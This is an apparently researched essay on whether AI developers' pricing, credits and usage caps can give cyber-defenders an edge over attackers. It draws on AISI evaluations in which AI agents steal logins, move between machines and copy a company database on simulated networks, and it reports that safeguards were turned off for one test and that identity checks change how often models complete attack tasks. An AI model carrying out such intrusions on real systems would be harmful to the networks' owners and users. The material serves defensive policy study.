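# Can pricing and usage caps steer dual-use AI towards defenders?

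## What are the levers, and who are they meant to favour?

Differential access means shaping who can use a capability so that people who would prevent harm gain more from it than people who would cause it. Companies that run closed AI models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, can attempt this by setting each customer's price and usage limit. They can give a water utility's security team free use, charge a stranger full price, or cap a new account at a few hundred dollars a month. The idea matters most in computer security, where the skill that finds a weakness in a system can be used to repair it or to exploit it. But attackers can also pay, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so it is far from obvious that prices and limits can help defenders more than attackers.

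### How companies sell access

Developers measure use in tokens, small chunks of text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates in *Pricing* that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. Customers pay one rate for input, everything the model reads, and a higher rate for output, everything it writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic's list prices, the published rates per million tokens, are $8 for input and $40 for output on Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model on general sale. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, points out that OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6.2 Astra are the same.

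The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A customer who has it read one million tokens of source code and write 200,000 tokens of analysis pays $8 for the input and $8 for the output, or $16 in total. Anthropic halves both rates for work sent in batches, so a customer who can wait for the answer pays $8.

Usage credits are prepaid model use, which a company may give away or sell below list price. A credit that covers 90% of the bill above leaves $1.60 to pay, but the price of later analyses depends on how the credit is given. If the company takes 90% off every token, each such analysis costs $1.60, so a customer with $16 to spend can buy ten instead of one. If it gives a fixed $14.40, the first analysis still costs the customer $1.60, but the second costs the full $16.

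Many individuals buy a subscription instead. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the Max plan costs $100 a month and has one usage limit that resets every five hours and another for the week. Both are five times as high as on the cheaper Pro plan. Anthropic says subscribers who run out can wait for the reset or buy more use.

Customers who pay by the token also face usage caps, meaning any limit on how much they may use, whether per minute, per week or in money. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and no cap for customers who negotiate their own terms. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap sooner. Anthropic also limits use per minute. For the earlier Fable 5 models, these caps range from 500,000 to 4 million input tokens,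 depending on the tier.

Anthropic says it sets these limits to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and the second reason has nothing to do with security. When the company secured more computing power through a deal with SpaceX, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). A change in a cap is therefore weak evidence of any policy towards attackers.

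### Why a long run costs less than the list price

Serious security work rarely consists of one question and one answer. The customer sets up an agent, a model that works in a loop: it reads some code, runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. At every step the model needs the whole conversation so far, and at $8 per million tokens that would soon become expensive. To avoid processing the same text again, the provider keeps the processed version in temporary storage, the cache, and charges much less for reading it back. For Fable 5.2 the cached rate is $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. The bill, in the formula that OpenAI gives its business customers, then has three parts:

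cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

with each quantity in millions of tokens. Anthropic adds a surcharge of at least 25% on input that it stores for later.

The blended price is the total cost divided by the total tokens used. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for their own daily work. The median step involved about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. At Fable 5.2's rates, a step of that size costs about 4 cents before the storage surcharge: 2.4 cents for the cached conversation, 0.7 cents for the new input and 0.9 cents for the output. Without the cache, it would cost 97 cents.

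Over the whole collection, 95.7% of input came from the cache. The developers used 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, worth about $40,400 at list prices, for a blended price of about 73 cents per million. That is higher than in the smooth step above, partly because most of the models in the sample had a smaller cache discount and partly because the stored text expires. After a long pause, a developer may have to pay for the entire history as new input. In later figures from the same project, on the SyFI TraceLab site, steps that followed a tool's result drew 97.8% of their input from the cache, against 83.2% for steps that followed a message from a person. An unattended search for flaws is therefore close to the cheapest way to use a model, per token, for attackers and defenders alike.

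Mistaking list price for blended price can badly distort a cost estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack skill, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is a blended price of about 85 cents per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output. The writer Drew Breunig had earlier put the cost of a run of the same length with Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, explains that Breunig had charged every token at that model's output price of $125 per million. Mythos Preview did cost five times as much per token as Opus, so Crosley's rough estimate is a few hundred dollars.

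Caps loosen in the same way. A monthly limit of $500 allows 62 million tokens of new input at $8 per million, but more than 680 million at a blended price of 73 cents. Anthropic also leaves cached input out of its per-minute count. In its example, a customer with a cap of 2 million input tokens a minute who draws 80% of input from the cache can process 10 million a minute.

### Attackers, defenders and dual-use work

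A dual-use capability can be used for both harm and protection. Searching a program for flaws is one example. The model reads the source code and finds a place where the program accepts a message without checking its length. It writes an overlong message and sends it to a test copy, which crashes, confirming the flaw. So far, an observer could not tell what the work was for. A customer who maintains the program would next write a patch, a corrected version for users to install. A customer who wants to break in would write a message that takes control of the program instead of just crashing it, then look for machines that still run the old version.

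Attackers and defenders would be charged the same for everything up to the crash. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might lead to responsible repair or to a break-in. The later steps don't always separate the two either, because defenders also write working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious or to test their own network. "Attacker" and "defender" therefore describe whether someone intends to use the capability to cause harm or to prevent it.

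Defenders range from large software makers with their own security departments, for whom $85 is a trivial expense, to the organisations that OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* singles out for subsidy. These are water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Some of these maintainers are volunteers with day jobs. OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software, and adds that small teams with little time or money maintain many of the critical projects.

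Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked "budget, manpower and time" for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A cheaper model helps directly with the budget, but it helps with manpower and time only to the extent that it does work a person would otherwise have to do. Someone at the water company still has to read the findings and take the pumps' control system offline to update it.

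### One price, different prices, different quantities

The simplest design is one price for everyone, which a company can raise or lower without knowing anything about its customers. The batch discount belongs in this category because anyone can use it. But a price change applies to both attackers and defenders, so it can shift the balance between them only if they react differently.

A company can instead charge different users different prices. OpenAI offers every verified government body half off the commercial price of Daybreak Blue, its service for cyber-defenders, and Anthropic gives eligible nonprofits a discount on its plans for organisations. Credits for selected users work the same way. Volume discounts, which Anthropic negotiates case by case, also vary the price, but they favour large buyers, so they suit a large software maker better than a small water utility.

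A company can also charge everyone the same price but allow some users more usage than others. Anthropic already does this with spending caps, and the cap for its highest standard tier is 400 times the cap for its lowest. It assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, not by purpose. New customers may start below the lowest standard tier, partly to guard against fraud and abuse. A volunteer maintainer and an attacker who both signed up yesterday are therefore in the same position, and a patient attacker who pays on time can move up.

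A company can charge everyone the same price without knowing who they are, but it must tell users apart to give them different prices or usage caps. For security work, companies usually do this through verified access, checking who a user is and what they do before granting it. The check can wrongly give a discount to an attacker with a convincing front company, or charge full price to a real maintainer who has no employer to vouch for them. Even a cap that is the same for everyone requires the company to know which accounts belong to the same customer, because someone with ten accounts would otherwise get ten allowances.

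Unlike refusals and bans, none of these designs blocks a request. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes training its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, and monitoring that can block an answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the account for enforcement. An attacker cannot get past a refusal by paying more. A higher price deters only people to whom the answer is not worth the money, and a cap makes users do less or wait.

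Companies use all of these tools at once, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a restricted-access model that has the same underlying model and list price as Fable 5.2. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky requests, and sells Mythos only to vetted organisations. If security teams find more flaws with Mythos than with Fable, price cannot explain the difference.

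### What would count as favouring defenders?

According to Breunig, whom Crosley quotes, a defender must spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. On that view, only relative prices matter. If each side has $1,000 and the price halves for both, each can buy twice as many tokens and neither gains an advantage. If the price falls by 90% for the defender alone, the defender can buy ten tokens for every one the attacker buys.

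But a defender with ten times the tokens may fix far fewer than ten times as many flaws. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* analysed eight models on a standard set of programming tasks. It found that two runs at the same task could differ as much as 30-fold in tokens used, and that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate cost and then levelled off.

A better test is whether a change in price or caps raises the defender's chance of success relative to the attacker's. For a single flaw in a program, let *d* be the chance that the defender finds it and gets a fix installed before anyone exploits it, and *a* the chance that an attacker finds it and breaks in first. The rest of the time, nobody finds it. The change favours the defender if *d*/*a* goes up.

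Some invented numbers show why the comparison has to include both sides. Suppose a price cut raises *d* from 40% to 60% and *a* from 10% to 20%. A company could truthfully advertise that defenders are repairing more flaws, but the ratio has dropped from 4 to 3 and break-ins have doubled. Suppose instead that a price increase lowers *d* from 40% to 36% and *a* from 10% to 6%. Defenders repair slightly fewer flaws than before, but the ratio rises from 4 to 6.

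The ratio can mislead on its own. If *d* rose from 20% to 60% while *a* rose from 10% to 20%, the ratio would improve from 2 to 3 even though twice as many attacks succeeded, so *a* should also be tracked separately. Both chances are hard to measure. A company knows how many credits it has given out and perhaps how many flaws its customers have reported, but *d* depends on fixes that users have installed, and *a* depends on break-ins that victims may discover months later or not at all.

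## Why try to favour defenders at all?

The idea of favouring defenders grew out of an older argument about which technologies to develop first. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) warned that how people handle technologies such as machine intelligence and nanotechnology may decide whether humanity has a future. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

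### Putting the protective technology first

Changing the order in which technologies arrive appeals most to people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology for good. Bostrom later conjectured that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology allows. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the order would matter even then. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed the arrival of European ships in the Americas.

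In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into guidance for research funders and regulators. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk, and bringing forward safety, defensive and substitute technologies that reduce it. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology, like the code locks that have made nuclear weapons harder to misuse since the 1960s. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one as it is but reduces the harm, as seat belts do in cars. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

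Sandberg also gives an example from computer security. Powerful quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to put new encryption in place before such machines exist. Having the new encryption doesn't help an attacker break anyone else's.

Favouring defenders works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg describes a failure of foresight from the 1960s, when the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used his book in the stealth bomber project.

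Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software. These should keep people safe without anyone having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

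### From different technologies to different users

An air filter is of little use to someone who wants to spread a disease, but a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. A funder can't speed up the defenders' tool and slow down the attackers' when both use the same one. Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. A company that sells such a technology can still choose who gets it, when and on what terms.

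To favour defenders through pricing and usage caps, a developer has to keep control of its model. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which developers let people use a model, usually over the internet, without handing it over. The developer can then restrict how people use the model and stop them from removing the restrictions. Shevlane aimed to prevent dangerous uses while preserving safe ones, but structured access also lets a developer set a separate price and usage cap for each customer.

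Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to spread and in demand. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily carry the code across borders. A closed model has a single point of decision, because one company decides who may use it. An open-weight model is more like the encryption code, because people can easily copy and share it.

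In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked out how a developer might use this control to help defenders. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* says developers often decide whether to restrict a capability by considering how people could misuse it, without also asking which defenders could use it safely.

### Which defenders should get what?

IAPS proposes three approaches to differential access, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous. As a rough measure of danger, it suggests AISI's scale, which runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that scores 2 in one area of computer security and 5 in another counts as a 5. Each approach also has its own version of discounts and usage limits:

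| Approach | Who gets the capability | Discounts | Usage limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Nearly everyone | For all users, with few conditions | Higher for chosen groups of defenders |
| Manage access | Verified users, in tiers | For verified defenders and the firms that serve them | Higher for verified defenders |
| Deny by default | A select few | Case by case, for essential defenders | Capacity reserved for the most important defenders |

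Developers then grade defenders by how much others depend on them and how well they could secure and use the tool. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft, Apple and the large cloud companies, score highly on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", which include many operators of power and water systems, matter just as much but lack the staff or equipment to adopt AI easily. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can quickly use the tool to benefit everyone. They are also numerous and hard to oversee, so IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model becomes much more dangerous.

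A discount would matter least to the keystone defenders, which already have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI. IAPS sees more value in cutting costs for critical organisations that are short of money. But it doubts that access alone would do much for an energy company with decades-old control equipment and no AI specialists. It would put more effort into the firms that sell security products to such companies. On that reasoning, a water utility might gain more if its security supplier got a discount than if it got one itself.

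The report treats usage limits as a crude tool. A low limit holds back a biologist or a translator as much as someone looking for software flaws. Raising the limit for chosen defenders avoids that problem. The report also discusses lowering prices for defenders. To hold attackers back, it relies on identity checks, blocked requests and limits on less trusted users.

### What has to be true

Differential access assumes that defenders can act on a head start. IAPS suggests, for instance, that major software makers might get 90 days to search their own products with a new tool before its wider release. Suppose a maker needs 10 days to find a flaw and 30 to write the fix, and a customer takes another 60 to install it. The customer is still exposed for 10 days after attackers get the tool. The danger may begin as early as day 40, when the fix comes out, because attackers can compare the old and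 new versions of the program to find the flaw. The most important evidence here is therefore how quickly people install fixes.

A head start in finding software flaws also does nothing to stop break-ins that exploit careless settings. IAPS lists five attacks on critical infrastructure, and misconfiguration was the main problem in all five. In three, by its account, the attackers exploited no major software flaw. The operator of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline attacked in 2021, had not required a second login check for remote access. A model that reviewed the company's settings might have helped, but one that searched its software for unknown flaws probably would not have.

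The argument also assumes that attackers can't get the same capability immediately. They can wait for an open-weight model to catch up, steal a closed one, take over a customer's account or, if they work for a rich enough state, build their own model. Each route takes time, money or skill, and defenders' head start lasts only as long as the quickest one takes. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in ability and on the price of resold access.

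Finally, the company must be able to tell defenders from attackers well enough. IAPS suggests looking at an organisation's legal status, security record and certificates, and running background checks on its staff for access to the most dangerous capabilities. Wrongly turning away a small defender may leave its own systems exposed, but an attacker who is wrongly let in can go after many victims and pass the results to others. Attackers may also find it easier to steal an approved defender's login than to pass the check themselves, so the number of stolen accounts matters as much as the number of false applications.

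A discount can still be worthwhile after some failures that would make a restriction useless. If anyone can already buy the capability at list price, a company that mistakenly gives an attacker 50% off lets them do up to twice as much for the same money, but doesn't give them a new ability. And if attackers already have an equally good open-weight model, restricting the closed one mostly hurts defenders, while a subsidy can still help those who couldn't otherwise afford it. IAPS similarly suggests that once open models match a developer's own, the developer may do best to promote access as widely as possible among defenders.

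A subsidy also doesn't require companies to agree with one another. Sandberg discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one actor can take a harmful step alone. The more actors there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the step and take it, even if they all mean well. If three companies restrict a capability and a fourth sells it to anyone, attackers can buy from the fourth. Being able to act alone helps protective work, because one willing funder is enough to start it.

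### Objections and replies

Critics can object that attack and defence are often the same act, so there is no separate capability to give defenders. IAPS accepts that the skills overlap. It proposes judging the user as well as the request, so that the model can write a working attack for a verified researcher that it would refuse to write for an unverified user.

For the most dangerous models, IAPS suggests that the developer keep the tool and sell its results. The developer would simulate an attack on a customer's network and report the weaknesses to that customer alone. This service resembles an idea in *Beyond Defensive Technology*, which discusses technologies that work only when people use them for defence. But it would be expensive to set up, and IAPS warns that charging enough to recover the cost may price out the defenders who need it most.

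Restricting access can also leave everyone who isn't selected worse off. IAPS calls this danger an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain a powerful tool by other means while most defenders are still waiting for permission to use it. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are especially exposed because they are attractive targets with little money for security.

Not every defender needs to use the tool to benefit from it. If Microsoft uses the model to fix a flaw in Windows, a school is protected once it installs the update, even if nobody at the school has used the model. This is a good argument for starting with companies whose products many others use. But starting there doesn't help with software that the school commissioned for itself, or with a password that nobody has changed in ten years.

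Buterin's work suggests a more political objection, which is that a company choosing which defenders get help has power over who is safe. He warns that where attack is easier than defence, someone may set themselves up as a protector and stay in power permanently. He also counts identity checks and surveillance among the harms that badly designed rules can cause. IAPS recognises part of the problem, in that a security firm applying for access may compete with the developer reviewing its application. It suggests that an independent body could vet applicants, and it wants developers to explain how they choose.

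A published discount for every verified water utility leaves a company less room for favouritism than a private decision about each one. But somebody still has to decide which groups qualify, and that can go wrong. In one scheme for funding public goods that Buterin helped design, public support determined how much money each project received. Visible projects did well, and obscure but essential software got nothing. A company that gives credits to the defenders it has heard of could easily overlook essential ones in the same way.

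Others argue that attackers will press on regardless of the rules, so defenders should focus on moving faster. Sandberg's history of bans gives this some support, because researchers and businesses usually comply while criminals are already breaking the law. Buterin likewise argues that when a society tries to hold back technology, whoever cheats most will get ahead.

But Buterin found the opposite criticism, from people who work on AI safety, the most compelling response to his 2023 essay. They argued that if extremely capable AI may be only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defences first, and someone must also slow down the dangerous uses. In reply, he considered making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over by hacking. That would give a utility a financial reason to secure its systems even if no company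 offered it a discount. If liability proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

He regards both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Restricting a closed model is temporary for the same reason, and the delay helps only if defenders repair their systems before attackers can run an equally capable model themselves.

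## What does an AI-run attack or defence cost?

Higher AI prices can deter attackers only if AI use makes up a large part of an attack's cost, and discounts can help defenders only if cost was limiting their use of AI. In published tests, the AI bill is usually small. A single attempt at a security task has cost from under a dollar to, by a rough estimate, a few hundred dollars. But many attempts fail, so the cost per success can be much higher than the cost per attempt.

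### How much do extra tokens help?

People who test how well AI agents can attack computer systems usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, which keeps the tests affordable and easy to compare. Until late 2025 the limit rarely affected the result, because many models lost track of their work and stopped making progress before they reached it. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, checked whether the limit still made little difference.

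In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's loop. Both let the agent condense its earlier work so that a long run would fit within the amount of text the model can read at once.

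The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Each doubling of the budget in AISI's tests raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

When each doubling of tokens adds the same gain, further gains soon become expensive. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens, and the five after that take 40 million. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a success rate six times as high for 25 times the tokens.

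Even so, AISI's average run cost only about $10 and its most expensive run less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. AISI cautions that the samples are large enough to show the trend but too small to give exact success rates. It also cites results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which suggest that the trend may not hold for all software engineering. A very large budget may therefore help a defender less in writing fixes than in finding flaws.

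Newer models gain the most from a larger token budget, but they can also do more with a small one. AISI's standard tests allow only 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable from year to year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results on the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them within the cap, but needed more tokens to do so on the sixth. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six within the cap.

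### The cost of one success

Irregular proposes a simple way to account for failed attempts:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, that each attempt uses its whole budget, and that every doubling of the budget adds five percentage points to the success rate. These invented figures show what happens:

| Budget per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
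|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $2 | 6 | $200 | $33 |
| $4 | 11 | $400 | $36 |
| $8 | 16 | $800 | $50 |
| $16 | 21 | $1,600 | $76 |

With a budget of $1 per attempt, nearly every attempt ends before the agent has made progress, so the cost of each success includes the cost of 99 failures. Above $2, the extra money increasingly goes on attempts that would fail at any budget, perhaps because the model made a fatal mistake early on, followed a useless lead or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success on their difficult tasks fell and then rose as the budget increased.

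In the example, an attacker who can restart as often as they like should spend $2 on each attempt, so a company's $4 cap per attempt would not affect them. But the same cap would stop anyone whose task needs $10 of work in a single attempt, however often they restart, and that could just as easily be a defender searching a well-tested program for its last few flaws.

A company can also make successful attacks cheaper by releasing a better model at the same price per token. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Assuming both models cost the same per token, Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper.

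### A simulated attack on a company network

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. The agent starts on an ordinary machine inside a company's network, without any passwords. According to Crosley, it must then explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine, break into the system that builds the company's software, and copy an internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

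Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts later that month, only about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3.

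By July, four closed models on general release had completed the range, and the two most capable did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. These figures come from a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3, which its developer was about to release as an open-weight model, completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

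The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also included a route for the attacker to find, and the agent begins after the break-in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but not that it could defeat a well-defended network.

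The lack of defenders makes repeated attempts look better than they would be in practice. Crosley calculates that a model which finishes 3 times in 10 would finish at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, compared with about 65% for a model that finishes 1 time in 10. Both calculations assume that the network stays the same and that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. On a real network, the first clumsy attempt might lead the security team to change every password.

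A completed attack on this range probably cost about $1,000 in the spring of 2026. AISI put a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so ten Mythos runs would have cost roughly $4,250. With three successes, that is about $1,400 per completed attack. At the newer version's success rate, it would be about $700. These figures are rough because they assume that Mythos Preview used as many tokens as Opus and drew as much of its input from the cache.

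AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately placed route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, in a Russian news article on the test, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

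That $50 is the cost of the fastest run, so the average may be higher. AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, while an ordinary customer would face them. But every attempt succeeded, so there are no failed runs to pay for. Eight months after a model first completed the easier range, the token cost of a harder attack may have been well below $1,000.

### Must defenders outspend attackers?

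AISI's April results led Breunig to a gloomy theory of computer security in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. Models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, and Breunig argues that if a model keeps finding ways to break in for as long as someone keeps paying, a defender has to spend more tokens looking for weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. Breunig writes that "you don't get points for being clever" and compares this to proof of work, the system some cryptocurrencies use to decide who adds the next entry to their records. Computers compete by trial and error, and whoever does more computing has a better chance of winning.

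Breunig's figure of $12,500 per attempt wrongly priced every token as output. It would mean about $42,000 per completed attack, some 30 times the estimate above.

Correcting the price does not refute the argument, because cheaper tokens are cheaper for both sides. Breunig expected prices to fall and argued that "the cost is fixed by the market value of an exploit" (an exploit is a working method of breaking in). If a break-in is worth $10,000 to an attacker, they can profitably spend up to $10,000 looking for one, however many tokens that buys. The defender's spending then has to keep up with what the break-in is worth. Crosley largely accepts this, but adds that lower prices let more people afford to attack.

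Spending more than the other side helps, but much less than Breunig's comparison with proof of work suggests. In a cryptocurrency, a small participant who doubles their computing power roughly doubles their chance of winning. In AISI's token-budget study, doubling the tokens added a fixed number of percentage points, so each extra token helped less than the one before. Suppose each doubling adds five points and an attacker succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker with half the budget would succeed 25% of the time, compared with about 15% under proof of work.

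Some models also stop improving. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. If a model can't manage the next step, a larger budget mostly leads to more failed attempts.

Defenders can also share their spending. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (a title borrowed from Breunig), points out that everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from the tokens anyone spends on securing it. If 1,000 companies each put $100 towards checking a library they all use, each benefits from $100,000 of searching. Breunig agrees that shared libraries may end up more secure, but notes that attackers will also spend more on them because they are more valuable targets. Each company also has an incentive to leave the spending to the others.

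Crosley's main practical objection is that defenders are no longer short of tokens. At the prices AISI has published, a company can easily afford to search its own systems, but somebody then has to work out which findings matter. If that is right, a defender could outspend every attacker on tokens and still lose because it has only one engineer to check 400 possible flaws.

### Would a spending cap hurt attackers more?

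Breunig's theory equates defence with finding weaknesses, but security teams also investigate incidents by searching records of computer activity to learn who broke in, how, and what they touched. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested whether spending more on an agent helps as much with this work as with attack.

The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a small test system and find a hidden piece of text, and it gets three guesses. The defence test was an old training competition from Splunk, a company whose software stores and searches computer records. The agent answers 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. Correct answers earn points, but hints given after wrong answers reduce the score. The agent can search the records for free but is charged for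 some outside look-ups, such as $1.29 for the past ownership of a web address.

Every puzzle and question was run three times. Each attempt had a cost cap, usually $2.10, that the agent wasn't told about. On the attack puzzles, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. On the investigation, doubling its cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it used its tools about 11% more.

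The cost per successful attack also rose with the cap. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent an average of $1.03 per solved puzzle under the lower cap and $1.45 under the higher one. The additional puzzles it solved under the higher cap cost about $4.60 each.

One possible explanation, from Kassianik and colleagues, is that an agent with more to spend on a puzzle can try more commands and recover from a false start, but in an investigation it often spends the extra money on further searches after missing the record that mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best investigation score, 93.9%, and used its tools only 603 times, compared with 4,450 times for DeepSeek V4 Flash at the same cap.

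Other models make the contrast less clear. To see what a lower cap would have done, the authors took finished runs and counted any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The gains from spending beyond $0.80, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Attack puzzles | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
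| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Spending above $0.80 helped GPT-5.5 more on defence than on attack, because it had already solved most of the attack puzzles for less than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro's zero gain on attack means little, since its attack runs had a $0.75 cap. An $0.80 cap would therefore have hurt attack more for two of the models and defence more for GPT-5.5, which was also the best at attack.

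The comparison for DeepSeek V4 Flash also has a weakness. Its attack scores come from one set of runs, counted with and without the lower cap, so raising the cap could not lower the score. Its two investigation scores come from separate sets of runs and can differ by chance. The uncertainty range for the change in the investigation score runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so the authors call it inconclusive. Some attempts, including 14 of the 93 with the higher cap, also hit a 250-message limit before they reached their spending cap.

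The models may also have seen the answers in training, since Splunk published the competition in 2017 and their training data could include discussions of it. To check, Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions, without any tools. GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6%. The paper does not report this check for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need a larger budget to find it, so extra spending could look less useful here than it would be in a new investigation.

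Refusals had a much larger effect than any cap in the study. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack puzzle but scored 88.4% on the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the puzzles at first, and 87.2% after the authors' account had passed the first level of OpenAI's identity check. Its investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period. Other things may have changed between the two dates, so the authors don't attribute the differences to the check alone.

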